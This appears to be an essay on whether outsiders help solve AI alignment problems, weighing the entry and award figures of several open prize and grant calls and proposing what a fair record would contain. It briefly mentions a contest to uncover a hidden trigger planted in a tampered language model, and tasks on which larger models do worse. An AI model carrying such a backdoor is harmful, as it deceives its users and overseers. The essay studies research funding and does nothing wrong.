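His 75% is a guess based on personal experience, and it covers people from machine learning, the field closest to alignment. A toxicologist's first idea might be different, or it might be one that machine learning researchers discarded long ago. To find out, someone would have to sort the entries to an open call by idea and compare the variety among newcomers with the variety among specialists. Variety seems the right thing to measure because, in the InnoCentive data, problems that drew entrants with more varied interests were solved more often.

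Other researchers replied that the ideas may not be bad. One, who posts as evhub, considers them reasonable directions, though each is a whole research topic and not yet a solution. Radford Neal pointed out that the usual reason for rejecting an idea may be mistaken, in which case the field needs someone who can see the mistake. Contest judges are likely to accept the usual reason, so they may reject an entry that is right.

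A later commenter, a self-described senior researcher from another discipline, argues that insiders are the ones whose ideas are too correlated. The commenter recommends putting outsiders into teams with experts, and admits to having an interest in the matter. InnoCentive's win rates come from contests in which strangers work alone, so they would be weak evidence about such teams even if they were free of selection effects.

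johnswentworth doesn't want to keep newcomers out. He would fund them to find the holes in their first ideas, and his tentative impression is that one training programme saved the typical participant about three years. Another commenter worried that a newcomer who has already heard a plausible explanation for a flaw in the conventional wisdom is less likely to discover the flaw. If naïveté is what makes outsiders useful, training uses it up.

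Mathematicians are the outsiders people in AI safety have discussed most recently. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 discussion, one commenter doubts that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter", and another thinks many of the mathematical problems are either ill-defined or too hard. If they are right, the problems that organisers can put in an open call may be the less important ones. Firms already had this difficulty with research problems they couldn't describe in two or three pages.

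One participant asked whether the older strategy of turning alignment questions into small mathematical puzzles had ever drawn in anyone who went on to do useful work. Nobody gave a number. The mathematician who started the discussion calls recruitment to alignment research "a stretch goal". The main aim was for academics to hear the basic arguments about the risks before they take jobs at AI companies.

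### What the prizes and calls recorded

There have been enough open calls in AI safety to provide some figures specific to the field. In the table, "Missing" means that a figure was not published with the totals, though the organisers may have it.

| Call | Entries | Awards | Awards per entry | Withheld or refused | Entrants' fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | about 99 | 17 | 17% | missing | missing |
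| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32 | 16% | at least one prize | missing |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | 11% | the Grand Prize and all five Second Prizes | missing |
| Alignment Project, first round, 2025–2026 | over 800 | 60 | under 8% | 41 shortlisted proposals | missing |
| Another UK AI Security Institute grant call | over 300 | 20 | under 7% | 62 shortlisted proposals | missing |
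| Jane Street and Dwarkesh contest | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |

The last column shows why an outsider win rate can't be calculated for any of these calls. The other columns also need careful reading, because "entry" and "award" mean something different in each row.

The AI Alignment Prize paid for publicly posted articles on alignment and set no particular problem, so it has no solve rate. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported over 40 entries in the first round, far more than they had hoped for. A later summary, *2017 2019 AI alignment prize*, gives 40 entries and 6 winners for the first round, 37 and 5 for the second, 12 and 2 for the third, and 10 and 4 for the fourth. But the 12 in the third round were participants, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev, who did not limit each person to one entry until the fourth round. The four prizes in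 the fourth round went to five people, because one winning piece had two authors. The summary also gives the total paid as $50,000, although its figures for the separate rounds add up to $60,000.

The share of entries that won rose from 15% in the first round to 40% in the last. This is poor evidence that the entries improved, because the organisers had promised a minimum prize pool and received only ten entries in the last round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because participation had been falling (*Announcement*). At least one winning topic has lasted. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave a first prize to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for their work on embedded agency, the problem of reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act on. In 2026, alkjash was still recommending the subject in *AI safety for mathematicians*. Demski and Garrabrant were already alignment researchers,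 so their success is not evidence that outsiders can contribute.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to "elicit latent knowledge", which means training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a combined total of $274,000. Counting the mentions as wins would raise the success rate from 16% to 28%.

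None of these awards meant that someone had solved the problem. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center promised to publish the proposals with counterexamples, and it later released a paper on an open problem still central to its own approach. If only complete solutions count, the contest's success rate was apparently zero.

The number of winners in the first round is also easy to get wrong. The Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and counted eight winners, but it lists only seven different people, one of whom won both alone and with a partner. It would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky if he had not been on its board. Whoever excluded him must have known the proposals were his, though the judges may have scored them before they learned this.

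The Alignment Project is a grant programme, so it funds promising plans rather than finished solutions. The UK AI Security Institute received 800-odd applications to the project from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the 60 funded projects, but does not break down the applicants by field. Readers could therefore use the list of awards to work out economists' share of the winners, but not their success rate.

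The size of the budget largely determines how many applicants succeed. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the first round awarded over £27 million, about £450,000 per project. The programme had begun with just over £15 million, which at the same average would have paid for about 33 projects, a success rate of 4% with the same applicants. The Institute describes a similar competition for funding in its other call, where more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82 and the Institute funded 20. According to *Our priority research areas*, the Institute planned to reopen the Alignment Project in summer 2026, so there may soon be a second set of applicants to count.

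OscarD gives the prize money for the $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but not the number of entrants. Entrants had to work out the hidden trigger in a language model that the organisers had tampered with. This is a good problem for comparing outsiders with specialists because the organisers know the answer, so judges need not decide whether an idea is promising.

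Individual winners are easier to find than win rates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave a $50,000 first prize in its AI Worldviews Contest to an essay that used financial markets to argue about when advanced AI will arrive. The prize shows that an argument from economics can impress AI funders, but not how many other economists entered and lost.

### What a fair record would contain

For a fair record, the organisers would have to publish every problem before the contest opens and keep the unsolved ones in the count. One participant in the discussion about mathematicians has made a start with a public collection of over 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which AI models generated while he was writing a survey. The collection has no log of who attempts each problem and gives up.

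The organisers would then count how many people they invited and how many read the problem, entered and won. They would record each entrant's background at the moment of entry by a fixed rule. For example, they could count anyone who had published or done paid work on alignment before the call opened as an insider. They could also ask entrants for the 1-to-7 rating from the InnoCentive survey before anyone knew the result. They should also ask how close each entrant's expertise is to the method in the entry, because a language model engineer may be new to alignment and still be the obvious specialist for a problem about language models.

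All entrants, including those who gave up, would report their hours, and the organisers would report what they spent on prizes and judging. Judges would see the entries without names, which would be difficult in a small field where people post drafts online. The AI Alignment Prize required public posting, which made anonymous judging even harder. Specialists would need to work on the same problems with the same time and money. Someone other than the judges would check after a fixed period, perhaps a year, whether the winning results had held up.

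The record should now also include how much help each entrant had from AI. The mathematician who began the 2026 discussion describes amateurs who ask a chatbot to prove major theorems and succeed, while another participant thinks the big breakthroughs are coming from strong professionals who use the same tools. An outsider can now question a model about the literature, which an InnoCentive entrant in 2005 could not do. *United We Align* describes a precedent in FoldIt. The AI system AlphaFold overtook the players at working out existing protein structures, so the developers built it into the game and the players went on searching for new structures. A fair comparison would therefore include outsiders, specialists and a model working alone on the same problems.

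The Inverse Scaling Prize is the best documented of the calls. Its organisers asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, hoping to find cases where training encourages harmful behaviour. Such tasks are surprising because language models usually improve as they grow.

| A fair record needs | Inverse Scaling Prize |
|---|---|
| Every problem posted, solved or not | one open-ended request |
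| People who were invited or read the request | missing |
| Entries | 99, or "over 80 unique submissions" |
| Number of people who entered | missing |
| Awards | 11 Third Prizes |
| Background, recorded before judging | missing |
| Hours worked and cost of judging | missing |
| Judges who did not know the entrants | missing |
| Specialists on the same request | missing |
| A check on the results | tests on held-out models, and one later experiment |

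Even the number of entries is uncertain. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives 99 submissions, while the earlier *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* gives "over 80 unique submissions". The counts may differ because some people resubmitted a task. The success rate could be from 11% to almost 14%, depending on the count used.

The win rate also depends on what counts as success. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement after the first round, the organisers had 43 submissions by then and could award ten Third Prizes, five Second Prizes and one Grand Prize. They eventually gave 11 Third Prizes and nothing higher, because they had not found the robust problem with major long-term relevance that the Grand Prize required. So 11 of the 99 submissions (11%) won a prize, but none achieved what the organisers most wanted. Given that sample size, the true success rate for that harder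 goal could still be as high as about 3%.

This call's best feature is how the organisers checked the results. They tested the winning tasks on several held-back series of models and used crowdworkers to confirm that people find many of the tasks easy. But a result can pass these checks and still depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Results from the language model hackathon*, four participants added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for a winning task called hindsight neglect, and the model's accuracy rose from 35% to 81%. The finding may have been correct for the original prompt, but the weakness was easier to overcome than the prize might suggest.

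Background would be the easiest of the missing rows to fill, since it needs only a few questions on the entry form. Even with that information, a call of this size would be too small to compare win rates reliably. Suppose outsiders had sent 50 of the 99 submissions and won with seven, while insiders had sent 49 and won with four. Outsiders would have won 1.7 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 0.5 to 5.5.

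A study needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%. The Alignment Project had 800-odd applicants, so if half were new to alignment, the Institute could almost make that comparison from its own files. This would show whether newcomers were more likely to get a grant. To learn whether they were better at alignment research, the Institute would have to follow the 60 projects for several years and find out what the rejected applicants went on to do.

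### When a low success rate is good enough

A funder can reasonably run an open call while expecting almost every entry to fail. The Alignment Research Center's prizes came to about $1,400 per proposal. If judging each proposal also took two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, the contest would have cost about $313,000 for 197 proposals. If partial ideas were worth nothing to the funder and a complete solution were worth $100 million, the contest would pay for itself with a 0.3% chance of finding one, or about one chance in 63,000 per proposal.

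This leaves out the entrants' own time. If they worked as long as InnoCentive's survey respondents, about 43 hours each, the 197 proposals took some 8,400 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Whether a funder should count those hours depends on what the entrants would otherwise have done, which is another reason to record who enters. A month that an alignment researcher spends on a proposal takes time from other AI safety work, unlike a physicist's spare weekends.

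Much larger prizes are harder to justify. Assuming it attracted 8,400 hours of work, the Center paid about $33 an hour. In the middle scenario from Rethink Priorities, a $100 million prize attracts about 175,000 hours, or $570 an hour. The researcher estimated those hours by scaling down a guess about the Millennium Prizes, which offer large rewards for solving famous mathematical problems, and later doubted that they were a good comparison. One commenter on OscarD's post argues that organisers overestimate the importance of a big pot and underestimate the work of finding good entrants. If so, the money would buy little. The researcher concluded that the prize would be worthwhile only if it offered a reasonable chance of solutions that nobody would otherwise find, or greatly expanded the field's reach and prestige.

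These figures give little support to a particular outsider's claim to have solved an alignment problem. Suppose that one in 200 such claims is right. In the InnoCentive survey, taken at face value, a complete outsider was about 2.3 times as likely to win as a complete insider. Applying that whole ratio to the outsider's claim, despite the doubts about it, would raise the claim's chance of being right from 0.5% to just over 1%. Now suppose that a reviewer has a test that 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones would pass. If the outsider's solution passes, its chance of being right rises from 0.5% to about 8%, whatever her field.
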